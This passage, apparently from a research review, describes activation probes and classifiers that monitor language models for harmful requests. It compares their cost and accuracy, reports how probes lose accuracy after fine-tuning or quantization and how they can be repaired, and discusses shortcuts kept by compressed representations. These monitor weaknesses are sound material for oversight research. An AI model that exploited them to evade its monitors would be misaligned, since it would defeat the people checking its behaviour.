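Developers can also reuse most of the monitored model and retrain the rest as a classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with probes and separate classifiers at Anthropic. The training data contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included some disguised in ways absent from the training data and 2,500 that human attackers had used successfully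 on other models.

Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25 percent as much computation as the main model. A linear probe scored by the moving average added almost no computation and performed between separate classifiers that need 2 and 9 percent as much as the main model. A linear probe on the mean activation did worse than the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6 percent. The score was the area under the curve for false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, so it reflects how well each monitor works when few false positives are allowed.

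The moving average did well here, but on Gemini it flagged 75 percent of harmless security conversations. The two tests differ in subject, prompt length and choice of threshold, and a pooling rule that suits one may not suit the other. On high-stakes conversations, rules that used every token did better than rules that used only the most extreme ones, probably because the stakes depend on the whole situation.

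Retraining only one layer saved a great deal of computation but did not make the monitor more reliable. The same large model trained in full did slightly better on the test too, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one made no clear difference. The retrained layer matched smaller classifiers on the test despite a much higher loss on familiar data, as would be expected if restricting features helped. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the better features of the larger underlying model.

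They also tested cascades in which the probe or the retrained layer filtered out clearly harmless prompts and a fully trained model classified the rest. The cascades reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic production system that combines cascades with activation probes.

Probes have also grown. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Reflection AI with about 350,000 trainable weights, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The monitor reads activations from selected layers and updates a running state at each token, so its verdict reflects earlier messages. The developers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work, many of them produced by an automated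 attacker that tried different tactics in different software environments.

With a threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of difficult benign examples, the monitor caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, against 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text. This comparison may favour the monitor, since it was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels. The test passages were new but came from the same broad collection effort as the training data, so the result is better evidence about coverage than about an unexpected shift in inputs. In one serving setup, running the monitor on its own processor reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6 percent.

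### When the monitored model changes

Wider training data can't protect a monitor from a change in the model itself. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and prompts that the model should refuse.

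Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused such a drop in 43 percent of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54 percent. AUROC fell below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases.

Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for refusal probes. AUROC also understated the loss in performance at low false positive rates. For high-stakes probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of texts caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

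The signal was mostly still present in the updated model, but it had moved. New probes trained on that model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance in the cases Duan checked. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The old probe then scores A·h instead of the new activation h. All 111 cases that needed repair met a fairly lenient standard, which was to recover half of the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. For the personal-data probes, AUROC returned almost exactly to its original level.

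Principal components or sparse autoencoder features chosen on the old model could go out of date in the same way, because they are also fixed directions. Duan suggests that personal data may be fragile because the model represents it along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning easily disturbs. If so, keeping only the top principal components would remove the signal along with the unstable directions. Duan did not test restricted probes, so it is unknown whether any restriction makes a monitor last longer.

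### Few direct tests of restriction

These monitors succeed without a deliberate attempt to exclude shortcuts, but several compress activations. In Kramár and colleagues' attention probes, each activation first passes through two small layers of 100 units. Reflection's monitor also projects activations into a smaller space before processing the sequence. Unlike principal component analysis, both learn from the labels which information to keep, so they can keep a shortcut as easily as the intended signal if the shortcut predicts the training labels.

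Neither team reports varying only the width of this compressed representation, so it is unclear whether the compression helps the probe on new data, hurts it, or just reduces the compute needed to train it.

The effect of penalties on the weights is also hard to isolate. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 probe designs for the Gemini monitor. The final design penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes its projection directions to be perpendicular. It had the lowest false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts, 0.1 percent, and handled long prompts well. But it also had a new pooling rule and learned gates that control which parts of the activation pass through, so these results don't show whether the penalties helped. The search had also used some long prompts to score candidate designs.

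Anthropic used a weight penalty 100 times as strong for its mean-activation probes as for its last-token probes. This was partly because the moving average applies the probe to single tokens, which vary much more than averages, so a weak penalty could cause numerical problems. Anthropic chose the penalty through a search on similar data, but the published results don't compare different penalty strengths on the new attacks.

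For the Rakuten monitor, developers did compare probes on different features using the same real messages, but the best probe had more inputs than the raw-activation probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) provides a closer test. Its probes, much like Nyoma's, use each activation's similarity to a set of reference activations instead of the activation itself. They were compared with standard probes on the same language model, with the same training data and the same new test data. In a transfer from one set of mathematics problems to another, the similarity probe reached an AUROC of 0.753 and the standard probe 0.630. Across several sets of trivia questions, the similarity probe did better in every direction of transfer, by as much as 0.131. But on safety-guard data, the closest of the three to a monitor's task, it had no advantage,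 averaging 0.779 against the standard probe's 0.783.
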